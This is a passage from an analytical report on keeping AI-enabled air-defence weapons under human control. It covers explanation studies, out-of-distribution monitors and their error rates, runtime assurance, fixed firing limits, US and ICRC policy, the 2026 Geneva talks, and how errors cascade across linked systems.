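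| Counterfactual | Seconds to minutes | Several seconds | A label that flips easily, which may indicate unfamiliar input or deception |
| Similar training examples | Under a second, with a prepared index | Several seconds | Unfamiliar input |
| Concept score | Under a second, after long preparation | A few seconds per concept | Unfamiliar input, if an expected part is missing |
| Circuit tracing | Minutes or more | Hours | Unfamiliar input or a badly specified goal, in principle |

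Some of the six possible causes of a surprising act lie outside the network, so these methods cannot detect them. If a faulty link reverses the bearing of a real drone, the guns will fire in the wrong direction even though the map correctly highlights the drone.

For most of these methods, people take longer to read an explanation than the computer takes to produce it. *Learn to Rank* (2026) describes a method that produces a map without optimising it separately for each image, and the method competes with or outperforms those that do. But faster software can do little to shorten reading time.

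*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) gives some idea of how long people need. With an AI's help, participants took about 17 seconds to judge a short review and about a minute to answer a logic question, including reading time. If the gun crew took 17 seconds to understand a surprise, instead of the 12 assumed earlier, the halt time would rise from 25 to 30 seconds, and the example battery would make four wrong engagements instead of three. If the crew took a minute, the battery would make eight. An explanation would therefore have to improve the crew's judgement noticeably to be worth the delay.

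### Whether explanations help people reject wrong outputs

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Some saw the model's full formula, while others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same predictions, so any difference came from how the experimenters presented the model.

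People who saw the formula of an apartment-pricing model with only two inputs were better at guessing its predictions, but no better at catching its mistakes. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an imaginary apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than those who could not, and the same happened in a second experiment with lower prices.

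Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula distracted people from the odd apartment. In the fourth experiment, they showed some participants a note saying that the apartment was unusual, and the harm from showing the formula essentially disappeared. In the third, participants estimated every price before they heard about the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than those who saw it in the first two experiments. A crew whose guns turn south by themselves has neither advantage, because nobody has told it that the object is unusual and it sees the machine's choice before forming its own judgment.

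Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people to judge beer or book reviews or answer logic questions. They picked examples on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person, so that each could correct the other. On the beer reviews, the AI alone was right 84% of the time and people alone 82%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%. People who also saw highlighted words as an explanation reached 88%, which was not significantly different.

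The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. On the beer reviews and logic questions, they tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong. On the book reviews, they improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could spot those mistakes anyway. Only about 5% of a sample of participants who had explanations described using them to check the AI's reasoning.

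Bansal and colleagues point out that in the earlier studies they compared, which had seemed more favourable to explanations, the AI alone did better than the human and AI together. In one, people detected fake hotel reviews 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI's help about 75%. An explanation could raise people's scores in such a study just by persuading them to defer to the AI more often. Deferring more often would be dangerous for a crew whose job is to catch the weapon's rare mistakes.

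Later work is more favourable to explanations under certain conditions. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with an AI that was sometimes wrong. People followed fewer wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer easier to check. This fits the earlier results fairly well, because a route drawn through a maze is easy to follow, while highlighted words in a review don't make it much easier to check whether the review is positive.

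By that standard, the most useful explanation for a gun crew may be a simple one, such as a box around the second tree with the name of the sensor that detected something there. It doesn't show why the classifier assigned its label, but the crew can check it by pointing another camera at the tree.

### The dispute over explanations in combat

The US Department of Defense and the ICRC both treat explainability as relevant to the responsible use of AI weapons. DARPA ran a large programme on explainability from 2017 to 2021. Wood reports that it aimed to make models more explainable without losing much accuracy, and to help people understand, appropriately trust and manage them.

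Its managers, Gunning, Vorm, Wang and Turek, published a retrospective in 2021. They report that users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but that explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough, and the effort of reading them could make performance worse. They also report that explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, especially in unusual cases, which is nearly the opposite of what Bansal and colleagues found. The retrospective summarises many different projects and was written by people who ran the programme, so it is weaker evidence than a single large experiment, but it suggests that the type of task matters a great deal.

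There is also a legal case for explanations. In *Algorithmic fog of war*, Kwik and Van Engers (2021) argue that using fully opaque AI could violate the law of war, because people must be able to foresee what a weapon will do and explain what it did. They want states to build in interpretability during development and weigh it against performance. Much of their argument concerns reviews before deployment and investigations afterwards, when hours of analysis may be acceptable.

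Wood doubts that explanations would help much during a battle. An unsupervised weapon has nobody to read its explanations while it operates. Commanders could study likely explanations beforehand, but a list covering every angle, temperature and kind of light would be too long to use, and a shorter one might omit whatever later causes the error.

He argues that if a supervised weapon's explanation is short enough to read in combat, it will probably leave out subtle factors that influenced the decision, while one that includes them may take too long to read and require a computer scientist's training to understand. A crew that has seen many good engagements with sensible explanations may also start to treat the explanations as justifications and overlook a flawed one. Commanders might assume that anyone trained on one explainable system can operate another, and spend less time training people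 on the particular weapon.

Wood accepts that explanations are valuable to the engineers who design a weapon or investigate its mistakes. The Swedish defence research agency FOI similarly concludes, in a report quoted by the Inclusive Design Research Centre, that current techniques are "useful primarily for development purposes" and that more research is needed to show whether they also help users.

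This seems right for the methods available now. Wood's warning that commanders will cut training is only a prediction, but the experiments on apartments and reviews support his doubts about explanations as a safeguard against wrong outputs. The participants were online workers, though, and trained crews might do better. The survey of explanation studies described earlier found much weaker evidence of automation bias among experts working on their own tasks.

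Wood's favourite comparison, with his dog Buddy, is less helpful to his case. He can distinguish six kinds of sniffing, and he leashes Buddy at once if the sniffing means that Buddy has noticed food nearby and is searching for it. A stranger with a written description of each kind would struggle to tell them apart, because "faster and more frantic" means little to someone who has never seen Buddy sniff normally. This is a good argument for long experience with one system. But what Wood does depends on *why* Buddy is sniffing, so he does rely on an explanation, which he has learned to recognise without a display.

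A crew might learn to do the same between battles by reviewing recorded engagements, with saliency maps and outcomes side by side. Bansal and colleagues' results are a reason for caution here too, because explanations did not make their participants more accurate, even though the participants learned after each review whether they had been right. But they had only 50 reviews and about 13 minutes, while a crew could practise for months.

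## Monitors, limits and rules that do not depend on a diagnosis

Several safeguards give a crew some protection even when it cannot find out in time why its guns turned the way they did. The quickest is a monitor, a small program that runs beside the classifier and warns when an input looks unlike the training data.

### Detectors of unfamiliar input

The simplest monitors flag any label with a low softmax confidence, so they miss unfamiliar objects that the classifier labels confidently. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, went back to the raw scores and combined them into one number, the energy. In its simplest form, the energy of an image $x$ with raw scores $z_i$ is

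$$E(x) = -\log \sum_i e^{z_i}$$

Training lowers the energy of familiar images, so high energy suggests an unfamiliar image. Reversing the sign makes the score easier to read, because familiar images then get high values.

The three-class classifier described earlier gave "tank" a confidence of 0.976 for raw scores of 6, 2 and 1, and the same confidence for scores of −4, −8 and −9. The negative energies are 6.02 and −3.98, so this monitor can distinguish them. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a real network assigned 100% confidence to a familiar photograph and 99% to an unfamiliar one, but their negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11.

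Engineers choose a score threshold that most familiar images pass, and the software flags every image below it. Choosing the threshold requires no examples of unfamiliar objects. The calculation adds almost no delay because the classifier has already produced the scores.

But the energy is computed only from the scores. If a combine harvester gets scores of 6, 2 and 1, its negative energy is 6.02, the same as the tank's. If the scores grow as an input moves away from the training data, as Hein and colleagues showed they can, the negative energy grows too. Scores of 12, 4 and 2 give 12.0, so the monitor would rate a very strange object with those scores as more familiar than a tank.

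Researchers usually test a detector by setting the threshold so that it judges 95% of one kind of input correctly, then measuring the share of the other kind it gets wrong. In the 2020 tests, which used small photographs in ten classes, that share averaged 51% for softmax confidence and 33% for the energy score. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) gives results for networks that sort photographs into 1,000 classes. "Near" images resemble the training classes, and "far" images are clearly different.

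| Network | Unfamiliar images | Error of the energy score | Lowest error of any method listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, a standard image network | Far | 38.4% | 16.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Near | 68.6% | 59.8% |
| ViT-B/16, a newer design | Far | 85.4% | 27.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | Near | 93.2% | 61.2% |

Researchers differ on whether they fix the share of familiar images accepted or the share of unfamiliar images caught at 95%. An error of 59.8% can therefore mean that the monitor wrongly flags 5% of familiar images and misses about 60% of unfamiliar ones, or that it catches 95% of unfamiliar images and wrongly flags about 60% of familiar ones. Neither monitor would be much help to a gun crew, whose hardest cases are unfamiliar objects that resemble familiar ones, such as a crop-spraying drone that looks a lot like an attack drone.

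A newer type of detector uses a model trained on both pictures and text. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports an error of 18.2% for one such detector on a set of far images and 60.9% on a set of near ones, so near images are difficult for this approach too. All these tests used ordinary photographs, and results on thermal or radar images could be better or worse.

A monitor also has to suit the particular classifier. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their training. No detector was best on every version, and several of the strongest did very well on the standard version but much less well on some others. About a fifth of the variation in performance came from how well a detector matched a version. Detection improved with classifier accuracy up to the standard version's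 76%, then got slightly worse.

If engineers release a retrained classifier every few weeks, they need to retest the monitor each time, even when the new classifier makes fewer mistakes.

A monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs can also miss wrong labels on familiar ones. GRAM, one of the steadier detectors, uses patterns of activity throughout the network. Given one familiar and one unfamiliar image, it picked out the unfamiliar one about 90% of the time. But when Krumpl and colleagues used it to separate the network's mistakes on familiar images from its correct answers, it did no better than chance. A crew could not rely on this monitor to warn them when the classifier mislabels an ordinary truck.

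### When detection cannot be learned

Better detectors will probably reduce these errors, but there is a mathematical limit on how well they can be guaranteed to work. Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), call detection learnable if, as the number of training examples grows, the detector's error approaches the lowest that any available detector could reach. This must hold for every mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs under consideration, even though the training examples are all familiar.

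Let α be the weight given to errors on unfamiliar inputs, such as their share of everything the weapon sees. A detector *h* has an error rate $R_{\text{in}}(h)$ on familiar inputs and $R_{\text{out}}(h)$ on unfamiliar ones, and its overall error is $(1-\alpha)R_{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha R_{\text{out}}(h)$. Detection is learnable only if, for every α,

$$\inf_h \left[(1-\alpha)R_{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha R_{\text{out}}(h)\right] = (1-\alpha)\inf_h R_{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha \inf_h R_{\text{out}}(h)$$

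Here "inf" means the lowest value that any available detector can reach or approach. The condition requires that a single detector can do as well on each kind of input as a detector specialized for that kind.

Suppose 20% of attack drones and 20% of crop-sprayers produce exactly the same radar picture, and the training data contain only attack drones. A detector that accepts everything makes no errors on attack drones, and one that flags everything makes no errors on crop-sprayers, so the right-hand side is zero. But a single detector must either accept or flag the shared picture. If half the objects in the sky are crop-sprayers, it gets at least 10% of all objects wrong, so the condition fails. Whether it should accept or flag the shared picture depends on how common crop-sprayers are, which the training data don't show.

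Fang and colleagues also proved that detection can be unlearnable when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. For one basic type of network, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A digital camera meets this condition, but it can produce so many different images that this offers little reassurance. Fang and colleagues conclude that, in practice, detection is learnable when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones, and that no single algorithm should be expected to work everywhere. This fits the test results.

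Later work has softened the result. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, call the earlier theory "highly pessimistic" and point out that detectors work reasonably well in practice. They use a weaker definition of learnability that lets the amount of training data needed differ from case to case, which turns several of the negative results positive. This would reassure a weapon's buyer only if somebody could say how much data the buyer's case needs.

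### Why most alarms are false

Even a very good monitor gives mostly false alarms if wrong engagements are rare. Suppose 1 engagement in 1,000 is wrong, and a monitor flags 95% of wrong engagements and 5% of right ones. In 100,000 engagements, 100 are wrong and the monitor flags 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 right ones, so 95 of its 5,090 alarms, or about 2%, are correct.

The alarm still raises the probability of error from 0.1% to 1.9%, and silence lowers it to about 0.005%. But by the stopping threshold worked out earlier, a crew should halt the guns on this alarm alone only if a wrong engagement is at least 53 times as bad as stopping a right one. That may be true on a quiet day beside a village, but is unlikely during a heavy attack.

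This monitor is also much better than the ones in the table. Suppose every wrong engagement involves a near unfamiliar object and every right one involves a familiar object, an assumption that favors the monitor. At the lowest error for near images on ResNet-50, either 0.8% or 0.16% of alarms would be correct, depending on what the error figure means.

To make half the alarms correct, engineers would have to cut false alarms from 5% of right engagements to about 0.1%. They could also require two monitors to agree. If both were as good as the first and failed independently, 27% of the joint alarms would be correct and the pair would still catch 90 of the 100 wrong engagements. Two monitors that use the same classifier's scores would not be independent, so one should use a different sensor.

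Combining the alarm with the crew's own surprise works well only if the monitor rarely flags surprising engagements that are right. In an earlier example, 10% of surprising engagements were wrong. If the monitor flagged 95% of those and 5% of the right ones, an alarm during a surprising engagement would be correct 68% of the time. But right engagements often surprise the crew because the target is new, like the drone among the branches, and the monitor is designed to flag new targets. If it flagged half of the right ones instead of 5%, only 17% of those alarms would be correct.

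Engineers could connect the monitor to the guns so that an alarm stops them without waiting for the crew. This saves most of the halt time, but every false alarm would also stop the guns. In an attack by ten drones, a monitor that flags 5% of correct engagements has a 40% chance of stopping the guns at least once, assuming the alarms are independent. If each stop lasts 25 seconds and the battery normally launches every 10 seconds, each stop prevents two or three launches. An enemy who knew about the monitor would also have a reason to make its drones look unfamiliar.

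### Runtime assurance

Aircraft engineers have had more success with *runtime assurance*, in which a simple controller that they have checked thoroughly can override a complex one that they cannot check as well. The complex controller flies the aircraft until it is about to cross a safety limit, at which point the simple one takes over and carries out a prepared response.

The best-known example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which the US Air Force began to install in F-16 fighters in 2014. The complex controller is usually the pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious. The system uses the aircraft's position and motion and a stored terrain map to continually calculate whether an emergency pull-up would still clear the ground. When almost no margin is left, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity.

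For flat ground and constant speed, a rough formula for the height lost during a recovery is

$$h = v\,t\sin\gamma + \frac{v^2}{(n-1)g}(1-\cos\gamma)$$

Here, *v* is the speed, *t* the time needed to roll upright, γ the angle of the dive, *n* the strength of the pull in multiples of gravity and *g* the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². An F-16 that dives at 30 degrees and 250 metres per second, and needs one second to roll upright, loses about 340 metres of height. At 60 degrees it loses about 1,000 metres. The system must act above that height, whatever caused the dive.

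Auto GCAS has saved at least ten pilots. In 2016 it recovered the aircraft of a student who had passed out in a hard turn over Arizona. Its designers gave the highest priority to doing no harm, then to staying out of the pilot's way, and only then to preventing collisions. They ranked the priorities this way because pilots would have switched off a system that kept interrupting them at low altitude. Air-defence crews would probably also switch off a monitor that kept stopping their guns.

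### Whether target identity can be checked like altitude

Engineers cannot copy Auto GCAS directly to check a weapon's choice of target. Instruments can measure an aircraft's height above the ground without relying on the pilot's judgement, but no instrument can measure whether a drone is hostile. To check a classifier's label, engineers would need either a second classifier, which would be as hard to verify as the first, or written criteria like those that led to a Tornado being mistaken for an anti-radiation missile.

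Holding fire is also a less reliable emergency response than pulling up. Pulling up is nearly always safer than hitting the ground, so Auto GCAS can take over without analyzing the situation further. Holding fire is safe if the target is a crop-sprayer but can be fatal if it is a missile. A simple controller would have to tell the two apart to choose the safe action, which is the task the classifier failed at.

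A simple program can still check some facts that bear on identity. It can block fire on an object that answers the identification query correctly, is flying away from the base or is above a village. Engineers can verify such a program completely, and it would prevent some wrong engagements regardless of how the classifier labels the object.

Older cases suggest how much a monitor would help, although they involve rule-based systems and a person decided to fire. On the Vincennes, a program that compared successive altitude readings could have warned the crew that the airliner was climbing, because the ship had recorded the airliner's altitude correctly. On the Gettysburg, checking the identification signals would have made no difference, because the equipment receiving them was faulty. If a battery could not fire at anything that was climbing, an enemy could program a missile to climb before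 its final dive.

Runtime assurance is therefore much better suited to enforcing limits on where, when and how often a weapon fires than to checking what it fires at.

### Fixed limits and what they cost

The most direct way to limit the worst outcome is to cap the number of shots. The example battery carries 16 missiles and can launch one every 10 seconds, so it could make 16 wrong engagements if the crew is slow to halt it. If it must stop after every four launches and wait for permission to continue, it can make only four, however long the crew takes to understand the problem. Stock exchanges use a similar pause when prices move too fast.

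The cap reduces the number of missiles a battery can launch in a large attack. Suppose ten drones will reach the base in 100 seconds and every missile hits. Without a cap, the battery can launch ten missiles in that time. If getting permission doubles the wait after every fourth launch from 10 to 20 seconds, it can launch only eight, and two drones get through. If the officer who gives permission is dead or busy, the battery stops after four. Commanders could raise the cap when they expect a large attack, but this would remove some of its protection when the crew is busiest.

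A time limit reduces the number of objects a weapon encounters. If a Harpy could search for only 30 minutes instead of two and a half hours, it would pass about a fifth as many objects that it might mistake for an enemy radar. But an enemy that knows about the limit can switch off its radars for half an hour. Part of the Harpy's value is that radar crews have to keep their radars off for as long as it might be overhead.

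Limits on where a weapon may be used keep it away from places with many civilians, and can also keep its classifier in surroundings like those in its training data. According to ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group), the image recognition in Project Maven, a US military AI programme, was at first trained only on data from the Middle East and Afghanistan. When the military tried to use it to follow refugees in Ukraine after Russia's invasion, it was of little use until the developers added satellite images of Ukraine. A rule confining the software to regions in its training data would have prevented the poor results, but would also have left analysts without the software until the new images were ready.

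An area limit does not protect people inside the area. Russian operators reportedly sent the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia to a single gas station, about as small an area as anyone could choose. The limit also works only if the weapon can determine its position, and satellite navigation is one of the first things an enemy will jam.

Restricting the types of target helps most if the restriction uses something sensors can measure. "Fire only at tanks" gives no protection against a classifier that labels harvesters as tanks. "Fire only at objects faster than 200 metres per second" rules out every crop-sprayer and nearly every bird, however the classifier labels them. That rule would suit a ship that has to stop fast missiles, but it would make the guns at the air base useless for their main job, which is stopping slow drones.

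Designers must also decide what a weapon does when it loses its radio link. It can return, destroy itself, hold fire, continue to a target a person has already chosen, or choose its own target. Holding fire is safest for bystanders, but an enemy can then disarm the weapon with a jammer. According to ARI, the strongest military argument for autonomy is that a platform waiting for instructions "goes inert" without communications. The risk of an unintended engagement is also highest in those conditions, according to ARI, because nobody can recall the weapon.

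Letting a drone without a link continue to a target that a person has already chosen is a reasonable compromise for short flights. The drones in Ukraine's September test worked roughly this way, with the guidance software locking on to the vehicle for the last 500 metres or more. The longer the drone flies without a link, the more likely it is that the target has moved or civilians have arrived.

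### The duties in the US directive

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires several of these limits but leaves the people who design and use each weapon to set most of the numbers. Its central rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A commander may exercise that judgment beforehand, by deciding where, when and against what to activate the weapon, so a person does not have to approve each engagement.

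Under the 2023 text, an autonomous weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operators intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle must not choose new targets when its link fails. The text has no matching rule for fully autonomous weapons, since they choose targets without a link.

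The directive also contains duties relevant to the halt time. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls readily and see the system's status, and they must have clear procedures for turning its functions on and off. Developers must test the weapon in realistic conditions and against an adaptive enemy, and again after software changes. These duties address several problems from the Patriot and Gettysburg cases, but the directive sets no maximum halt time and no minimum performance for a monitor.

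Senior officials have to review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The example battery would probably be exempt, because the directive excuses supervised weapons that defend a staffed base or a ship against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target objects and not people. The exemption makes sense because these defences have a long record and little time to act. But if engineers replace the written rules in such a weapon with a learned classifier, that record comes from a different kind of software. The directive requires a new review when an approved weapon changes substantially, but it is less clear how this applies to a weapon that never needed the original review.

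As Outlook India points out, the policy's existence does not show that all US systems operate with the same degree of human involvement. The department can also change the policy without a vote in Congress, because it is not a law.

### The Red Cross position and the UN talks

The ICRC wants binding international rules. It would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict and those that target people directly. For other autonomous weapons, it has proposed since 2021 to limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of use, to keep the weapons away from civilians, and to require supervision that allows people to intervene in time. The limits on target types, duration, area and scale are nearly the same as the fixed limits described above.

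The ban on unpredictable weapons is harder to apply. A learned classifier can be quite predictable in the conditions where engineers tested it and very unpredictable elsewhere, so a state could argue that its weapon complies as long as it is used only in those conditions. Inspectors would need to know what the conditions were and whether any monitor on the weapon can detect when it has left them. The results on near images suggest that today's monitors often fail to detect this.

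At the UN, states discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) reports that before the review conference in Geneva, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it would be binding. The experts' 2023 report had already listed limits on target types, duration, area and scale among the measures states should take where necessary, so the main dispute is more about whether to make the limits law than about the limits themselves.

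Castellanos-Jankiewicz criticises the experts' latest text for leaving out what happens after a weapon loses contact. The text covers human control before and during deployment, but once an enemy jams a drone, only the instructions it was given before launch still matter. It may be impossible to establish afterwards what the drone detected or attacked. He also objects that the text assigns no responsibility to the companies that build the systems. He is arguing for a treaty, but the ten quadcopters in the reported Ukrainian test show that the problem he describes is real.

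The conference opened on 16 November 2026 and ran past its scheduled end on the 20th into the early hours of the 21st. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of a *Guardian* report, attributes the talks' failure to Russian objections in particular.

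The conference instead gave the experts two more years. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that they are to develop an instrument, which could still be a binding protocol, and recommend its legal status. According to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, some delegates objected to "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop". Bot Mutiny gives the phrase as "to elaborate by consensus". The verb may matter less than "by consensus", which allows any one country to block the result in 2028.

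Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC said states had missed an opportunity. It also pointed to a resolution calling for negotiations, which 163 states had supported in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. States could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as they did to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty.

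For now, the agreement "does not itself create new restrictions" (NetNewsLedger, *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules*, 2026). The law of war still applies, including the duty to take feasible precautions to spare civilians.

### A minimum time to decide

In April 2026, ARI proposed that the US Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it but would have to notify Congress. Defences that must respond without delay would be exempt. The rule is meant to make human involvement the norm and require the military to justify each exception.

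ARI bases the five-second figure partly on a laboratory study of automated driving. The study found that people with less than about three seconds can hardly form any picture of a situation, that their understanding improves until about seven seconds, and that more time adds little. Five seconds is therefore meant as a minimum, not as enough time for a good decision. ARI acknowledges that operators also need training, a display that shows the basis for the machine's recommendation, and commanders who expect them to question it.

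The most obvious objection is that five seconds is too short. ARI itself argues that when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less, an operator cannot understand and override a recommendation, so the difference between automatic and manual modes becomes meaningless. By that reasoning, a five-second window would often give people only a formal chance to object. The crew of the example battery needs 20 seconds to notice a problem, understand it and decide. In the survey on identifying aircraft, civilians had ten seconds in the easier rounds and still followed wrong AI advice in an estimated 18% of cases.

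The evidence from combat is also weaker than it looks. ARI writes that the Patriot operator in the Tornado shootdown had less than ten seconds between detection and impact, but the British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide. If the inquiry is right, the crew had far more time than the proposed law would guarantee and still shot down the aircraft. The law might exempt the Patriot anyway, as a time-critical defence.

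For some weapons, however, five seconds is too long. A missile at 300 metres per second covers 1.5 kilometres in that time, and a ship's last-resort gun may have to hit it within about that distance. The exemption for time-critical defences has to cover guns like these without letting makers claim it for every weapon. The delay would have little effect on the battery at the air base. It could use the 10 seconds between launches for the decision on the next target, so only the first launch would come later.

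A weapon without a radio link cannot give anyone a decision window. It would need a waiver on every mission, or an operator who chose the target before the link failed. ARI may intend this, but the rule would restrict autonomy most in the situation where ARI considers its military value greatest.

The proposal also does not specify what happens if the operator does nothing for five seconds. If the weapon then holds fire, the law in effect requires human approval, and an overloaded crew may let real attacks through. If it fires, the crew has to notice the error without a prompt, which people did badly in the experiments on automation bias, even after training. This choice could easily matter more than whether the window lasts five seconds or seven.

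ARI's second proposal would apply earlier, before the military buys an AI system. The system's maker would have to show that it is robust and open to oversight, and supply a document describing its training data, the conditions in which it worked in tests, its known failures and the uses for which it is unsuitable. The document would set out the expected envelope, so that commanders could match limits on area and target type to it, but it would not cover undiscovered failures. ARI argues that Congress should act soon because these choices are hard to reverse once a weapon is in service.

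## How one wrong engagement can spread to other systems

A cap of four launches limits what one battery can do before somebody checks it, but it does not limit the battery at the next base. An error can reach other weapons in three ways. Identical weapons can make the same mistake, one system can pass its mistake to others as data, and opposing weapons can respond to each other's fire.

### Identical weapons

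Suppose an army has 20 batteries, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on any given day. If they fail independently, two or more will fail on the same day about once in 5,000 days, and all 20 will practically never fail together. But if they share a classifier that is confused only by a farm drone that appears everywhere on the first day of the spraying season, all 20 will fail together once in 1,000 days. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but the shared flaw leaves no working battery to take over.

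Scharre contrasts this with human error. People differ, so thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time. That is mostly right, although people who have had the same briefing can share a mistake. On the Gettysburg, a whole watch team mistook returning jets for missiles.

The Patriot shows how an army can deal with a shared flaw. Sixty batteries took part in the invasion of Iraq, and in training Patriots had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft. After one battery shot down the Tornado, the Army kept Patriot launchers on standby so that they could not fire automatically. An army can give such an order without diagnosing the flaw, as long as it suspects that other batteries have the same problem. Scharre thinks human involvement kept the Patriot's errors from becoming mass fratricide. But the order also left the batteries unable to respond at once, and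 a Patriot shot down the F/A-18 when an officer brought launchers back to "ready".

Buying different equipment does not always help. In a *common-mode failure*, one event disables several safeguards that seemed independent. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, an earthquake cut off the grid power, and the tsunami it caused came over the 30-foot flood walls and knocked out 12 of the 13 backup generators. Classifiers that an army buys from two makers could similarly fail together if both makers trained them on the same public images.

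### Errors passed on as data

Air-defence units share tracks so that a battery can prepare for something its own radar has not yet detected. If one radar's software mislabels a crop-spraying aircraft as an attack drone, the other batteries may receive the label without the measurements it was based on.

When one system copies another's label, the copy can look like independent confirmation. If three consoles show a contact as hostile but all repeat a single classifier's label, they provide no more evidence than one console would. Engineers can prevent this double counting by attaching the original source to every label, but only if every system in the network keeps that record.

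The Patriot unit that destroyed the F/A-18 acted on a false missile track, which could cause a launch even if the launchers worked properly. According to Scharre, the track was probably due to electromagnetic interference, possibly because the Army was using its radars in an unusual arrangement.

A person stopped a much more dangerous error on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. Soviet doctrine required the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, to report the attack to his superiors. He thought a US first strike with only five missiles made no sense, so he reported a malfunction instead. Sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered a false alarm from the satellites. Nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack.

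Petrov could judge the warning without understanding the fault because he had a good idea of what a real attack would look like. A battery commander who receives the label "attack drone" from a neighbouring unit has less basis for judging it, since attacks by a single drone are common.

### Opposing weapons that respond to each other

Suppose two armies place weapons on either side of a border and set them to return fire automatically. One weapon fires by mistake, and the other side's weapons respond. If each response is *g* times as large as the one before, the size of the response after *n* exchanges is

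$$r_n = r_0\,g^n, \qquad n = \frac{T}{\tau}$$

Here $r_0$ is the size of the first, mistaken attack, *T* is the time a person needs to step in, and τ is the time each exchange takes. If an exchange takes 2 seconds and a person needs 60 seconds, the person steps in after 30 exchanges.

| *g* | Size of the response after 30 exchanges (first attack = 1) | Total fire by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 237 | 1,419 |
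| 1.1 | 17 | 182 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 31 |
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 9.6 |

With *g* at 1.1 the response has grown about 17-fold, and with *g* at 0.9 it has almost died out. A commander would therefore need to know *g* quite precisely to predict which will happen. Reacting faster also helps. If a person could step in after 30 seconds, the response with *g* at 1.1 would be only about four times as large as the first.

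Neither army can work out *g* from its own weapons alone, because testing on a range would show how strongly its own side responds but not how strongly the enemy does. Suppose one side always returns 0.8 times the fire it receives, which its commanders might reasonably call restraint, while the other returns 1.5 times. Each round trip then multiplies the fire by 1.2, so after 15 round trips, or 30 exchanges, it has grown about 15-fold.

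The model leaves out most of what makes a battle complicated. Real weapons miss, run out of ammunition and destroy each other, and *g* would change as they did. One side may also respond with a different kind of action, such as firing a missile after its radar is jammed. The model also omits leaders who might decide to stop and third countries that might join in. Nobody has published a measured value of *g* for any pair of opposing weapons, so the table shows how sensitive such an exchange could be but doesn't estimate how likely it is.

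### The flash crash of May 2010

Analysts call a very fast, unintended escalation between automated forces a "flash war", after the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. That day the Dow Jones Industrial Average, a leading US share index, fell about 1,000 points in minutes. The staffs of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission reported the results of the official inquiry in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, in the trade publication FOW, summarises the inquiry in detail.

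Prices had already fallen about 2.5% that day when, at 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund's software began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The software kept its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

Some of the buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose software buys and resells very quickly. They built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts and then, between 2:41 and 2:44, sold about 2,000 of them. Meanwhile, trading volume rose, and the fund's software responded by selling faster.

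Soon the high-frequency traders' software was passing the same contracts back and forth. In about 15 seconds it traded more than 27,000 contracts, but the firms' combined holdings grew by only about 200. The price of the futures fell 5% in four and a half minutes, and the outstanding orders to buy shrank from $6 billion in the morning to $58 million.

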